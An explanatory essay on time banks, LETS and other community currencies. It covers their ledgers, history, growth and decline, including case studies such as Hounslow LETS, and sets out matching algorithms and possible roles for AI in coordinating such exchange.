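# What time banks and community currencies teach about exchange coordinated by AI

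## How time banks and community currencies work

A community currency is a unit of account that people in a group or locality use alongside national money. Members use it to trade with one another, often for services and sometimes for goods. In a time bank, members earn and spend credits for services, and an hour of legal advice earns the same credit as an hour of mowing a lawn. In a local exchange trading system (LETS), members set their own prices in a local unit, and each trade credits one account and debits another. Such schemes usually rely on a paid or volunteer coordinator to recruit members, arrange trades and keep them running.

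Members of the time bank in Kent, Ohio, trade everyday help. It had more than 530 active members when Truthout's *Digital Tools Are Fueling the Rise of New "Time Exchange" Solidarity Economies* (2025) described it, and the president of its board said about 70 percent were older women. Younger immigrant members carry heavy things upstairs for these women and often ask for help with health care appointments in return.

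### One trade through the ledger

LETS, and time banks that work the same way, record trades using mutual credit. Each trade creates a credit for one member and an equal debit for the other, so all balances sum to zero. Suppose Ruth and Omar both start at zero and count in hours. Ruth spends three hours repairing Omar's fence, and the bookkeeper writes +3 in her account and −3 in his. Ruth now has a credit, or positive balance, because she has given more help than she has received, while Omar has a debit, or negative balance, because he has received more than he has given.

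Omar can't do anything Ruth wants, so under barter the fence would not have been put back up. But Ruth wants to learn Spanish, which Lena teaches, and Lena needs lifts to the hospital, which Omar can give.

| Trade | Ruth | Omar | Lena | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ruth repairs Omar's fence, 3 hours | +3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Lena teaches Ruth Spanish, 2 hours | +1 | −3 | +2 | 0 |
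| Omar drives Lena, 2 hours | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Every row sums to zero because each trade adds to one account exactly what it takes from another, so total credits always equal total debits. On the first morning, all three accounts were at zero, so Ruth could earn only if Omar was willing to go below zero and the scheme let him. The three members exchanged seven hours of help, but there were never more than three credits at any time. The last trade reduced total credits from three to one because a member in debit worked for a member in credit.

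The first LETS, in the Comox Valley on Vancouver Island, ran on a telephone and an answering machine. Blacklock (2023), in *The Gift and the Market*, reconstructs the routine from the scheme's archive. A buyer found an offer in a monthly list, agreed a price with the seller, then rang the registry and left a message with both names and the amount. Only the buyer could authorise the transfer, so nobody could draw on someone else's account. Members could look up one another's balances. Former users told Blacklock that they had expected one another to contribute something before spending. Not everyone can follow this norm, because the first person to contribute needs a customer who has not yet contributed anything.

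The same small ledger shows three ways a scheme can go wrong. The first is hoarding, which means earning credits and not spending them. If Ruth had kept her three credits, Omar could still have returned to zero by driving Lena for three hours, but Lena would then have been three hours down, and no work between the two of them could have cleared the debit. The second is free riding, which means taking a scheme's benefits without contributing a fair share. Omar would have done this if he had moved away with a mended fence and a balance of −3. The third is a thin market, which has so few participants that requests often go unmet. If Lena had wanted a dentist, she would have found none among the three members.

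A scheme can limit the loss from a member who moves away in debt by setting a credit limit, the largest negative balance a member may run up. This also caps the supply of credit. If each of *n* members may go down to −*L*, the group can hold at most (*n* − 1) × *L* in credits, since at least one member must hold them. With a limit of three hours, Ruth, Omar and Lena could together hold at most six hours of credit.

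### Who issues the unit and who sets the price

Two questions separate the main designs: who brings the unit into being, and who decides how many units a job costs.

| Design | Who issues the unit | Who sets the price |
|---|---|---|
| Time bank | Members, when one helps another | A fixed rule: one hour, one credit |
| LETS | Members, when one buys from another | Buyer and seller |
| Printed local currency (Ithaca HOURS) | A local body that puts notes into circulation | Buyer and seller, with the note pegged to an average hourly wage |
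| Mutual credit between businesses (Sardex) | Member firms, when they buy within agreed limits | The seller's ordinary price in euros |

The time bank's rule leaves members nothing to haggle over, though it has drawbacks for skilled work. In the Comox Valley, by contrast, traders bargained in "green dollars", which they treated as equal to Canadian dollars, and the seller also set the share of the price payable in green. An item at $100 and "10% green" cost 90 Canadian dollars and 10 green. Fewer than half of the offers Blacklock found in the archive were payable entirely in green dollars, so even members with plenty of them needed ordinary cash for much of what was listed.

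Ithaca HOURS were paper notes worth $10 each, first issued in Ithaca, New York, in 1991. Their founder, Glover (1997), explains in *Ithaca Hours* that $10 was about the average hourly wage in the county, but dentists and lawyers could charge several HOURS for an hour's work. Valuing everyone's time equally was an aspiration, whereas time banks make it a rule. According to the Cleveland Fed's *Private Money* (1998), a business or individual who agreed to accept the notes received two on joining and more every eight months. An open monthly meeting, the Barter Potluck, voted on whether to keep to that schedule, and a tenth of all HOURS went to community organisations as grants.

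A paper currency avoids unpaid debits, which the Cleveland Fed saw as the main danger in a LETS, because nobody can hold a negative number of notes. But somebody has to judge how many notes the town can absorb. Glover answered "Reasonable is that it works" when the writer David Boyle asked him, in *Funny Money*, what a reasonable rate of issue was.

Sardex, the standard example of mutual credit between businesses, started in Sardinia in 2009. Its ledger works like Ruth's and Omar's. Firms start at zero, may overdraw up to a credit limit and pay no interest on the overdraft, according to the monetary-reform site Monneta. Each firm also negotiates a ceiling on the credit it will accept, the German broadcaster DW reported, and the operator expects balances to hover around zero over the year. The scheme hardly regulates prices. Members must charge the same in credits as in euros and take full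 payment in credits on any sale below 1,000 euros, according to Beyond Money's *Sardex, an emerging model for credit clearing exchanges* (2015). On larger sales they may ask for a mixture of credits and euros. Staff brokers help arrange trades, especially for firms whose credits are piling up.

The designs also differ in how they get the first trade going. Michael Linton, who founded the Comox scheme, recalled in the interview *LETS – origins, and what happened next* that his group considered giving every member 1,000 units, which seemed too many, then 100, which seemed too few, and settled on zero. A member who starts with 100 units and may not go below zero can spend just as much as one who starts at zero with a credit limit of 100, but people see the two differently. Linton's interviewer said that Will Ruddick, who builds mutual credit schemes in Kenya, keeps to positive numbers because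 members read a negative one as debt. Linton objected that "condescending to misconception is a bad idea in design". He also opposed credit limits and blamed them, along with committees and fees, for the failure of LETS to spread as he had hoped.

### Where the schemes came from

Most histories count the Volunteer Labour Bank in Osaka, Japan, as the first time bank. Teruko Mizushima published a prize-winning article on a "Labor Bank" in 1950 and opened the bank in Osaka, her home city, in 1973, according to Lietaer (2004), in *Complementary Currencies in Japan Today*. An hour of work earned one point, which bought an hour of any other member's work. *Japan's Volunteer Labour Bank* (2026), an article by Mari Nishitani for the publisher Grassroots Economic Organizing (GEO), describes how newcomers without points could pay cash at first and get it back once they had earned enough points, so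 they didn't have to start with a negative balance. The bank worked through neighbourhood branches small enough for members to reach one another easily, and branch staff matched needs with offers. Members under 65 also had to volunteer at least two hours a month without earning points.

Linton knew that time-based schemes existed when he and his neighbours started theirs in 1983, but his starting point was a local shortage of money. Interest rates had risen sharply, demand for timber had collapsed, and an air force squadron had left the valley, taking its steady salaries with it. Blacklock notes that unemployment on Vancouver Island passed 16 percent in 1982, double the rate of the year before. Linton reasoned that the valley had lost only its money, and that people still had their skills, tools and needs. A currency that members created by trading could not run short in the same way.

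In the United States, the idea came from Edgar Cahn, a lawyer who had helped found the federal legal services programme for the poor. After he had a heart attack in 1980, his doctors told him to expect at most two useful hours a day. He told Shareable that he disliked the idea of being useless, and that many other people were in the same position in the recession. He worked out the theory at the London School of Economics in 1986. A $1.2 million grant from the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation paid for six pilot sites to test whether such credits could keep old people out of institutions, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *Edgar Cahn's Second Act*. The credits were first called service credits, then Time Dollars. Cahn also persuaded the US tax authority not to treat them as income, arguing that they created a moral obligation but no enforceable contract. LETS members and holders of Ithaca HOURS,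 whose units had a dollar value, got no such blanket exemption.

Glover first tried a LETS. It never had more than sixty members and folded in 1988, after ten months, when the agency whose computer held the accounts closed. According to *HOUR Town* (Jacob, Brinkerhoff and colleagues, 2004), he turned to paper money partly because that experience made him want something more fluid, which people could use without belonging to a scheme or reporting each trade.

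### What the founders hoped for

The economic hope was to put idle people and idle capacity to work when national money was scarce, and to keep spending in the neighbourhood. In the Context Institute's *The LETsystem* (1984), Linton reported a turnover of $10,000 a month and reckoned that the system could handle $1 million. The next year, one of his associates wrote to the economist Milton Friedman, who called the scheme "a very desirable arrangement for voluntary cooperation" but did not expect it to replace the monetary system. Linton replied that he agreed. He wanted the two to exist side by side. That is a fair answer to Friedman, but a harder doubt remains, because a new unit helps only where members have something to sell that other members want.

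Mizushima and Cahn cared more about how exchange affects people. Both objected to one-way charity. Mizushima thought it set the giver above the receiver and caused shame, so she built her bank mainly for women at home and the elderly, to let people who usually received help also give it. Cahn said he hoped to "reweave communities", with each trade starting a relationship.

The two hopes call for different records. Stephen Beckett, who co-founded the time-bank cooperative hOurworld, told Truthout that some time banks decline because they succeed, as members become friends and stop recording their hours. This no doubt happens, but it is also a convenient explanation for an organiser, because the ledger looks the same when members have forgotten about the time bank. The former users Blacklock interviewed in the Comox Valley had joined for both kinds of reason and could not easily separate them.

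### Three roles for AI

Cahn expected from early on that computers would do part of the work. In *Edgar Cahn/Time Dollar*, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader reported Cahn's claim that computerised credits would bring supply and demand together more efficiently than barter, social agencies or the market, because trade would no longer need a "double coincidence of want". This claim conflates the effect of credits with the effect of computers. Credits let Ruth help Omar without wanting anything from him in return, and a paper ledger is enough to record them. A computer can also help Omar find Ruth.

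In AI-coordinated exchange, AI does some of the matching, bargaining, record-keeping or rule-setting. This kind of exchange can take three forms, which differ in who makes the decisions.

As a **clerk**, the AI works for a human coordinator. It keeps the lists and balances, drafts messages and suggests matches, such as Ruth mending Omar's fence. The coordinator decides whether to go ahead, and may know that Ruth has hurt her back. Ordinary software already does the simpler parts of this job. More than 200 time banks use hOurworld's free platform, whose newer version shows requests and offers side by side, tracks balances and handles private messages.

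A **shared coordinator** is one AI system that serves the whole group. It pairs Omar with Ruth directly and sets rules, such as how far Omar may go into debit. The older schemes gave these powers to different people. Branch staff made the matches in Mizushima's bank, and an open meeting in Ithaca voted on the supply of notes.

Each member has a personal agent, an AI system that searches, bargains and makes commitments for them. Omar's agent asks the other members' agents about fence work, arranges a day with Ruth's agent and debits three hours from Omar's account, possibly before Omar has spoken to anyone. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) instead takes community currencies as a model for coordinating AI agents, on the grounds that a small community can agree on its goals more easily, and in more detail, than the whole world can.

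How much each role involves depends on the currency's design. Personal agents in a time bank would negotiate only the task and the day, whereas in a LETS they would also negotiate the price and how much of it is payable in cash. A shared coordinator with full powers would set overdraft limits in a scheme like Sardex and decide how much money to print in one like Ithaca's.

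## How far these schemes grew and how they ended

Community currencies spread fast, and hundreds of places tried them in the 1990s and again after the 2008 financial crisis. But most schemes stayed small and their members seldom traded, so there was little trade for anyone to coordinate. Many soon closed.

### The counts

LETS spread fastest in Britain. A group in Norwich started the first British scheme in 1985, and only five existed at the start of 1992. By the end of that year there were about 40. LETSLink UK, which promoted the schemes, estimated 275 in 1994 and 450 in 1998, with as many as 40,000 members. Colin Williams and colleagues surveyed the whole country in the winter of 1998–99 and found 303 schemes with an estimated 21,800 members, or 72 per scheme. *LETS get real* (Aldridge and Patterson, 2002) concludes that the earlier estimates were probably exaggerated. That seems right,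 since a third of Britain's LETS are unlikely to have vanished within months. *Let's change* (Bove, 2017) still gives 450 schemes and 40,000 people as the peak, followed by a later count of 250. Measured from the survey's 303 schemes, the fall to 250 is about a sixth.

The survey also put annual turnover at the equivalent of £1.4 million, which Aldridge and Patterson calculate as about £64.50 per member. Turnover here adds what members spent to what they earned, so it counts every trade twice. The average member therefore bought about £32 worth of goods and services a year, or about 60 pence a week.

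Older LETS were larger and busier, so some researchers, including Williams in 1996, expected the younger ones to catch up as they aged. Aldridge, Patterson and Tooke (2003), in *Trading places*, suspected instead that the early schemes had been different from the start. In two schemes founded before 1991, 95 percent of members called themselves green, against 51 percent in those founded in 1995. Founders in a town like Stroud, in Gloucestershire, could recruit people who already shared a cause and often knew one another, while later founders in the big cities could not. Turnover per member was about £70 in the first national survey, in 1995, and slightly lower in the second, which gives little support to the expectation of growth. Even Stroud LETS, one of the most successful in the country, had an estimated 2,924 trades among 320 members in 1998, or about nine each.

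In the United States the number of time banks seems to have risen for longer. Gawthorpe (2017), in *Which characteristics of communities boost time-banking?*, cites counts of 59 from a 2007 study and 128 from a 2012 study, and found more than 400 in 2014. Xu, Sellers and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Longevity*, mapped over 480 for 2017. Part of this rise may come from a change in what was counted, because the figure of 128 covered only active time banks, whereas the later totals rely on umbrella organisations' records, which may include schemes with hardly any trade.

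The time banks Gawthorpe studied had 49 members on average and had been running for an average of a year and a half. She takes the year and a half as a sign of how briefly time banks operate, but it appears to be their average age at the time, which a wave of new schemes would lower however long they went on to last. About 15,000 American participants had exchanged about 1.5 million hours, or 100 hours each, but a single time bank, in Ward County, accounts for 1,000,535 of those hours in the data. Without it, the average is about 33 hours per person over the whole life of the schemes. Gawthorpe also finds that time banks exchange fewer hours in counties with more poor families, but a value as large as Ward County's can distort a regression on raw hours.

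Printed currencies have a clearer survival record. Collom (2005), in *Community Currency in the United States*, identified 82 that Americans had attempted since 1991, the year of the first Ithaca HOURS. He searched the internet and contacted coordinators to find out which were still active, and only 17 (20.7 percent) were.

Timebanking UK's *Year in Review 2025* (2026) lists 104 British time banks, another 61 in development and 25,723 people exchanging time. The charity's headline figure of 6.8 million hours is a running total, so it cannot fall. It was 6,805,104 in the annual review and 6,815,389 in a March 2026 newsletter. If the first figure dates from the end of December, members recorded about 10,000 hours in about the first two months of 2026, an average of less than half an hour each.

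Timebanking UK called 2025 "a year of growth", though its chief executive described 2024/5 as "one of our toughest times". In the year to March 2025, the charity's income fell to £90,983 from £248,326 the year before, and it spent £120,335, according to the Charity Commission's *Time Banks UK* entry.

Figures for other countries are older and vaguer. In *Transformative Social Innovation Narrative*, Weaver, Dumitru and colleagues (2015) mention several hundred established time banks in the United States, Britain and Spain. The Spanish ones were mostly in Catalonia, Andalusia and the Madrid area. Galicia's regional authority tried to start time banks there too, but most failed once the start-up money ended.

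### Hounslow LETS

The London Borough of Hounslow was the first British council to start a LETS explicitly as part of an anti-poverty plan. Its councillor for economic development had learned of the Stroud scheme, which the national press and television had covered, and council papers described LETS as "easy to start" and "low risk". In August 1994 the council appointed a development worker to set up a LETS and a credit union. The development worker worked with a health worker building a good-neighbour scheme in the west of the borough, and trading began that October. They called the unit of currency the crane, after a local river and the machine, because the scheme was meant to lift people out of poverty.

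The borough stretches 13 kilometres from the edge of Hammersmith to Heathrow airport and had just over 200,000 residents. The organisers considered running separate schemes on housing estates but chose a single one for the whole borough, to bring in a wider range of skills and to keep people from seeing it as only for the poor.

Aldridge and Patterson studied the scheme for eighteen months by taking part in it, interviewing members and analysing the complete trading accounts from October 1994 to March 1997. Full accounts are better evidence than the usual questionnaire, which depends on members' estimates of their own trading and may overstate how active a scheme was.

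By March 1997 Hounslow LETS had 130 members, its highest number. Of these, 53 percent had never traded, and only ten had traded more than ten times. Members made 186 trades in thirty months, about six a month. The accounts list each trade twice, once for the buyer and once for the seller, and five members account for 43 percent of the 372 entries.

| Trader | Entries | Cranes | Who they were |
|---|---|---|---|
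| A | 46 | 1,643 | A voluntary group, Cranford Good Neighbours |
| B | 35 | 480 | Close friend of C |
| C | 28 | 354 | Close friend of B |
| D | 27 | 603 | The council's LETS development worker |
| E | 24 | 199 | Traded only at organised trading days |

Hardly any of this is what the council intended. B and C were friends before they joined and mostly traded with each other. One of them said of these favours, "I would probably do this anyway", and explained that paying in cranes kept the scheme going. D was a council employee and, like E, traded only on the trading days.

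Cranford Good Neighbours made the most of the scheme. It used cranes to hire rooms, a nursery nurse and a cook for a lunch club and three groups for women and mothers. The cook could not read recipes or speak clearly, and the development worker said nobody would have given him a chance in the "money world". He ran the lunch club's kitchen and spent his cranes on lifts and haircuts. But the health authority paid the organiser of Cranford Good Neighbours, and after that post ended in early 1997, the lunch club and the three groups soon closed.

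Of the members interviewed, 89 percent saw the LETS as another way to create work for themselves. None was satisfied with how much they traded, and 78 percent said it had not met their expectations. Every percentage in the results is close to a whole number of ninths, so the sample was probably nine or eighteen people, too few to measure opinion across the membership. The interviews are more useful for explaining what the accounts already show. Aldridge and Patterson sorted the obstacles members described into four groups.

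Somebody in a LETS had to go into debit first, and members on low incomes dreaded it, even though they would pay no interest. One member, who knew their bank balance to the nearest five pence, imagined ordering a waistcoat for 100 cranes and thought "oh dear god, another overdraft". Trading also cost real money. Another member would not ring people on the off chance because of the phone bill, and others had to pay for transport or childcare. The state counted LETS earnings as income when calculating benefits, and although officials rarely enforced this, claimants feared losing money.

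Members wanted plumbers, decorators, gardeners, childminders and drivers. Over thirty months, however, the accounts show two trades in home repair or decoration and three in childcare, compared with 53 purchases of goods and 27 payments for entertainment at trading days. Several people who had sold things found nothing to spend their cranes on. One of them left because she could not count on finding someone by phone to do a job.

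**Organisation.** Volunteers had to update the directory, keep the accounts, send newsletters and organise the trading days. The committee had six members, all with other commitments, and at one point had not met for twelve months. The directory filled up with people who had moved, left or stopped offering the service listed. New members got little help, and one who had a tree cut down had no idea how many cranes to pay.

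Most members were strangers to one another, and many trades meant letting a stranger into the house with no assurance that the person could do the work. Some members thought the borough was too large and varied to be a community and would have preferred small groups in its separate towns.

These obstacles made one another worse. Members did not trust strangers, so they relied on trading days, which added to the committee's work. The overworked committee let the directory go out of date, and each trade then took more phone calls. This gave the poorest members, for whom the council had started the scheme, the most reason to give up. The load on the few volunteers increased further when the development worker's contract ended. Almost no one traded in the final year, and Hounslow LETS closed in August 1998. A smaller scheme opened the following year in Brentford, one of the borough's towns.

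The sequence is plausible, but a single case cannot show which obstacle mattered most. Aldridge and colleagues emphasize the council's role and the lack of grassroots support, yet schemes elsewhere had similar trouble. In West Glasgow 36 percent of members had never traded, and in King's Lynn 31 percent. The figure for Stroud was only 7 percent, but it comes from a survey of members, which people who never trade are less likely to answer.

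### A time bank that faded

Unlike Hounslow LETS, which never got going, a time bank in a city in southern Germany traded steadily for years before it declined. Citizens founded it in the late 1990s, and it still has about 100 registered members. Geographers who agreed not to name it obtained records of more than 6,000 transactions from 2009 to 2017. After they excluded work that members did for the time bank itself, 4,477 transactions among 192 people remained.

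The geographers drew a network for each full year from 2010, with a line from one member to another if the first had paid the second at least once. They used a statistical model to divide each year's traders into a core, whose members traded densely with one another, and a periphery with few links. Members who did not trade that year were labelled inactive. Each person had a sequence of eight labels, such as three years in the core, two in the periphery and three inactive. The geographers grouped similar sequences and found five typical paths.

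Thirteen people stayed in the core for most of the period, and 26 stayed loyal but traded only occasionally, in the periphery. Another group began in the core and drifted outwards. Most of the rest dropped out, some after many years but more of them soon after joining. Transactions peaked at roughly 760 in 2013 and then fell because too few people joined to replace those who left. The average age of members rose from 43 in 2000 to 56 in 2018.

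A membership total would not have shown most of this. The time bank depended on a small core, and it could lose many casual members without much harm as long as new people joined that core. Its trade shrank when established members did less and hardly anyone replaced them, though the ledger doesn't show why they did less.

### Whether closing counts as failure

Xu and colleagues object to judging time banks by how long they last. They held more than thirty interviews with founders and coordinators of 23 American time banks, and point to what some schemes left behind. After the Media Time Bank in Pennsylvania closed, a free store and a mutual aid group it had helped start carried on. The founder of a time bank in Philadelphia that ended after eight years said, "you can change people's lives in a year". Xu and colleagues also see a double standard, because economists call a company's closure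 a normal part of competition, while critics take a time bank's closure as proof that the idea does not work.

Xu and colleagues are right about the double standard. A scheme that served people well for eight years was worthwhile even though it ended. But their own measure of success is so forgiving that a scheme can hardly fail it. One founder whose time bank never opened told them she had enjoyed learning that "there's a better way to live", and they present this as another version of success. Nearly everyone they heard from had also founded or run the schemes in question, and they acknowledge that a fuller study would need to include ordinary members.

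A fairer test of a scheme is whether its members got what they joined for. In Hounslow, most interviewees had hoped for work, and more than half said the social side mattered no more to them than trading, but they did not get the trading.

Stephen Beckett suggests that time banks decline because members become friends and stop recording their hours. This is easier to check, at least in part. It cannot explain what happened in Hounslow, where more than half the members made no trades and so could not have made friends through trading. The two members who were close friends recorded more trades than any other individuals. Their entries make the scheme look busier than it was, whereas Beckett's explanation implies that the records understate activity.

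The explanation that members became friends and stopped needing the ledger also does not fit most of the closures that Xu and colleagues studied. Seven of their 23 time banks were already inactive when the researchers first contacted them. Two of the seven had never got past planning, and three had closed within a year of launching, which left little time for such friendships to form. Ten had closed by the time the researchers drew up their full list.

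| Members | Time banks studied | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 | 6 | 5 |
| 20 to 200 | 5 | 3 |
| 200 to 1,000 | 8 | 2 |
| More than 1,000 | 4 | 0 |

The sixth of the smallest schemes still had its software but no active coordinator. Xu and colleagues chose these time banks for variety, so the proportions do not apply to the whole country. A scheme that closes early also has no chance to grow. Still, if success were a common cause of closure, some of the largest schemes should have closed too.

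Members of thriving schemes also keep recording their exchanges. The president of the board in Kent, Ohio, told Truthout that almost everybody she knows seems to be in the time bank, and its members logged 3,900 exchanges in a year, about seven for each active member. Beckett's own time bank, in Portland, Maine, logged just over 1,600 exchanges among more than 1,500 members. People in Portland may do a great deal for one another without recording it, but many time banks elsewhere in Maine have folded.

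His explanation is most plausible for people like the Germans who drifted out of the core after years of regular trade. A ledger could help test it in such cases. If friendship is the reason, two members who used to trade often should stop recording trades with each other while each still records trades with people they know less well. If they have instead lost interest in the time bank, their trades with everyone should fall.

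## Finding someone who offers what you need

Hounslow LETS had an outdated directory, but even a perfect one would have helped a member who wanted a plumber only if the scheme had a plumber with time free. Computers are good at searching, so their value to a small scheme depends on how many of its failed requests an available member could have met.

### The arithmetic of a thin market

Suppose people in a town need 200 kinds of service and each member of a scheme offers three of them, picked at random. The chance that a particular member does not offer bicycle repair is 197/200, or 0.985. The chance that none of *n* members offers it is 0.985 to the power of *n*. This is 34 percent with 72 members, the average for British LETS in 1998–99, and only 3 percent with 237, slightly below the current average for a British time bank.

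A scheme with a couple of hundred members therefore probably includes someone who offers the service. But work, children or poor health may keep that person from helping. If each member is free for a given request only one time in ten, the chance that a particular member both offers the service and can come is 3/200 × 1/10, or 0.0015. Most requests then fail, even in the larger scheme.

| Members | No member offers the service | No member both offers it and is free |
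|---|---|---|
| 72 | 34% | 90% |
| 99 | 22% | 86% |
| 237 | 3% | 70% |
| 530 (about the size of Kent, Ohio) | under 0.1% | 45% |

Availability matters as much as skills because the calculation multiplies one by the other, so a directory that lists only skills leaves out information members need. With 237 members, the failure rate falls from 70 to 49 percent if either each member offers six services instead of three or each is free one time in five instead of one in ten. Doubling the membership has the same effect.

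The assumption that each member is free one time in ten is harsh for jobs that can wait, such as cutting a hedge. If a request can wait for ten occasions, and each member has a one in ten chance of being free on each, the failure rate drops to 49 percent with 72 members and 10 percent with 237. Waiting doesn't help with a request tied to a set time, such as a lift to the hospital on Tuesday morning.

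In other ways the example is too optimistic. People who join the same scheme tend to be alike, so their skills overlap more than if they were picked at random, and few members list three services. A revision of *Organizing Time Banks* (Andersson, Cseh and colleagues, 2018) reports listings counted in January 2019. The average active American branch of TimeBanks USA had 99 members, 115 offers and about as many requests. With one offer per member instead of three, a scheme of that size would lack 61 percent of the 200 services even if everyone were always available. A few branches with very long lists probably pull the average up, since the standard deviation was 749 offers. In New Zealand the average branch had 159 members and only 26 offers.

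### A trade that takes three people

People who could help one another may also fail to see how. Ruth's fence repair, Lena's Spanish lessons and Omar's lifts formed a loop, but no two of the three people could have swapped directly. Say a fourth person, Dev, joins them. He cuts hair and wants to learn Spanish, Lena would like a haircut, and each of the four has one hour to give this week.

Lena and Dev can spot their swap at once. If they make it, two hours change hands, but Lena has used up her hour, so Ruth gets no lesson and the other trades fall through. If instead Lena teaches Ruth, Ruth works for Omar, and Omar drives Lena, three hours change hands. Andersson and colleagues use the same pattern of wants, with numbers in place of names, to show that the most obvious trade can prevent a larger one.

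Credits already make such a cycle possible without a plan, but after Ruth mends the fence, she may never manage to spend the credit she earned. Andersson and colleagues cite research in which members found credits easy to earn and hard to spend. They think some people don't join because they might give more than they get back. If someone plans the whole cycle, everyone knows before they start what they will receive.

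Cycles are hard to find. A group of 99 members contains 4,851 pairs but 313,698 possible three-person cycles. A coordinator matching requests by hand will mostly notice pairs, and members using ordinary time-bank software see only their own activity.

### An algorithm for time banks

The system that Andersson and colleagues designed searches for all the cycles at once. Each member first states how many hours they can give in the coming period, whose services they would accept, and the most hours they want of each. Someone might accept one haircut but up to ten hours of babysitting. Members don't have to make the tedious and difficult judgment of whether two hours of gardening and a haircut are better than three hours of housekeeping.

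The next requirement is time balance. Write *xᵢⱼ* for the hours that member *i* receives from member *j*, and *xᵢᵢ* for the hours that *i* keeps because no trade uses them. If *i* has *tᵢ* hours to give, any permitted plan must satisfy

Σⱼ *xᵢⱼ* = *tᵢ* and Σⱼ *xⱼᵢ* = *tᵢ*.

The first sum counts the hours *i* receives and the second counts the hours *i* gives. Both include the hours *i* keeps, so subtracting them leaves hours received equal to hours given, and every member ends the round with a balance of zero.

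Many plans pass this test, including one in which nobody exchanges anything. The algorithm chooses a plan in which members exchange as many hours as possible. It represents each member twice, once as a giver and once as a receiver, and draws a line from each giver to every receiver who would accept their service. The receiver's limit sets how many hours the line can carry. Another line connects each member's giver and receiver copies. It carries the hours the member keeps, and each one adds one penalty point. The plan with the lowest penalty is therefore the one in which members keep the fewest hours. This is a minimum-cost flow problem, and computers can solve large ones quickly.

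Several plans may tie for the most hours, so the algorithm chooses between them using a ranking of members, which the time bank can draw by lot or base on earlier rounds. It keeps the tied plans that give the first member the most hours, then does the same for the second member among the plans that remain, and so on. This can divide the hours unevenly. Suppose two members have one hour each, two others have two hours each, and each member of one pair would accept help from either member of the other. Four hours can change hands, and the members with two hours could each receive one. Instead, the algorithm gives both hours to whichever of them ranks higher and none to the other. Drawing a new order by lot each round gives everyone the same chance of ranking high, but it doesn't make any single round more equal.

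Andersson and colleagues prove that no member can gain by lying about what they want. Suppose Ruth pretends that she would accept a haircut. If the algorithm gives her one, she is worse off than if she had stayed out, since the model ranks an unwanted service below no trade. If it doesn't, she gets as many hours as she would have by being honest, because the chosen plan was already available and her lie only added worse ones. Proving that she also can't gain by hiding something she does want takes a long argument about flows in networks. Intuitively, the algorithm returns as many of her hours as it can, and a shorter list leaves fewer ways to do that. The theorem assumes that the hours members can give are known, so it doesn't cover someone who understates their free time.

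The proof depends on treating all acceptable hours as equally good. In the model, a drive to the hospital tomorrow counts the same as an hour's weeding, and a careful decorator the same as a careless one. Lena can strike out drivers who live too far away, but she can't say she prefers the nearest. Letting members express even slightly finer preferences breaks the guarantee. Suppose two members have three hours each, and each would like two hours from the other but would take three rather than nothing. The algorithm makes them exchange three. Either can get the preferred two by falsely claiming to accept no more than two.

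A theorem that Tayfun Sönmez published in 1999 implies that, if members may have any preferences, no procedure can simultaneously balance everyone's time, leave no one worse off than without a trade, miss no beneficial trade, and ensure that no one gains by lying about their preferences. A time bank that takes urgency or distance into account must therefore give up one of these properties. The guarantee against lying is probably the easiest to give up, since neighbours have little to gain from lying to get an hour of gardening.

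Some of what makes a good match would be hard to write down. Timebanking UK's *Our Stories* reports that a consultant who trained British time banks in April 2026 suggests considering members' sensory and social needs when pairing them. A coordinator who knows the members can do this without asking them to fill in a form.

The algorithm also works in rounds, so it suits weekly lessons better than urgent jobs like fixing a burst pipe. It also relies on everybody turning up. If Omar's car breaks down after Lena has taught Ruth, Lena has given an hour and received nothing in return. A scheme would still need credits to record what it owes her.

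Another restriction is that each member supplies a single service. In *Efficient and fair trading algorithms in market design environments*, Yu and Zhang (2021) drop this restriction and let members offer and want several services. Their method solves linear equations in which what each person obtains equals what they give up, instead of picking out cycles. It needs no order of priority and can ensure that two members who contribute the same resources do not envy each other's results. However, it no longer protects against lying, because in one special case it reduces to an older procedure that people can manipulate.

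In 2018, one of the four economists used a version of the time-bank algorithm to help ten economics departments in Denmark, Norway and Sweden exchange seminar visits by 21 doctoral students who were about to look for jobs. Every student got an invitation, and each department hosted as many visitors as it sent. The visits were nearly interchangeable and could be planned months ahead, so the factors the algorithm ignores mattered little. The published version, *Organizing Time Exchanges* (Andersson, Ehlers and colleagues, 2021), presents the method as a tool for time exchanges in general, including exchanges of university places and tuition waivers.

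### What matching software has done for volunteers

No published trial seems to have tested AI matching inside a time bank. The Community Exchange Network's *CEN Newsletter* (2026) reports that the developers of CES2, new software for community exchanges, were still preparing a pilot in early 2026 and concentrating on making the software pleasant to use. The nearest field evidence comes from charities that match volunteers with jobs. Their volunteers earn no credits, but the charities have the same trouble finding a willing person at the right place and time.

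Food-rescue charities collect surplus food from businesses and take it to organisations that feed people. Volunteers claim each trip on an app. *Online Policies for Efficient Volunteer Crowdsourcing* (2020) draws on records and interviews from one such charity, Food Rescue U.S. Each volunteer there tended to claim the same sorts of trip, in the same areas and at the same times. When nobody claimed a trip, the charity could alert more people, but its local managers feared that too many alerts would put volunteers off. The charity therefore stood to gain from alerting the volunteers most likely to claim it.

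Another charity, 412 Food Rescue, adopted a recommender system that alerts the volunteers most likely to take each trip. On past data, the system raised the hit ratio from 44 to 73 percent, according to *A Deployment Study of a Data-Driven Volunteer Engagement System for Food Security*. The hit ratio is roughly the share of trips for which the system would have alerted the person who eventually went. Those trips had found a volunteer anyway, so this result shows only that the system is good at predicting who will go. Stronger evidence comes from a randomised trial, in which the system also significantly raised the share of trips that volunteers claimed.

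VolunteerMatch, an American website that has since merged with Idealist, had the opposite problem, with too many people choosing the same openings. It listed openings by distance and date, so everyone in a postcode saw the same few at the top. Some organisations got more volunteers than they could use and others got none. Researchers at several American universities wrote a new ranking, SmartSort, which moves an opening down the list each time someone responds to it, and tried it in Dallas–Fort Worth and Southern California. *Redesigning VolunteerMatch's Search Algorithm* reports that the number of openings with at least one response each week rose by about 8 percent and that total responses did not fall significantly. VolunteerMatch made the new ranking its default.

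A time bank could copy this simple reordering to spread requests among its members. That would give more of them a chance to earn and keep a popular handyman from being overloaded. But SmartSort only distributed the existing volunteers better, and the total number of responses stayed about the same.

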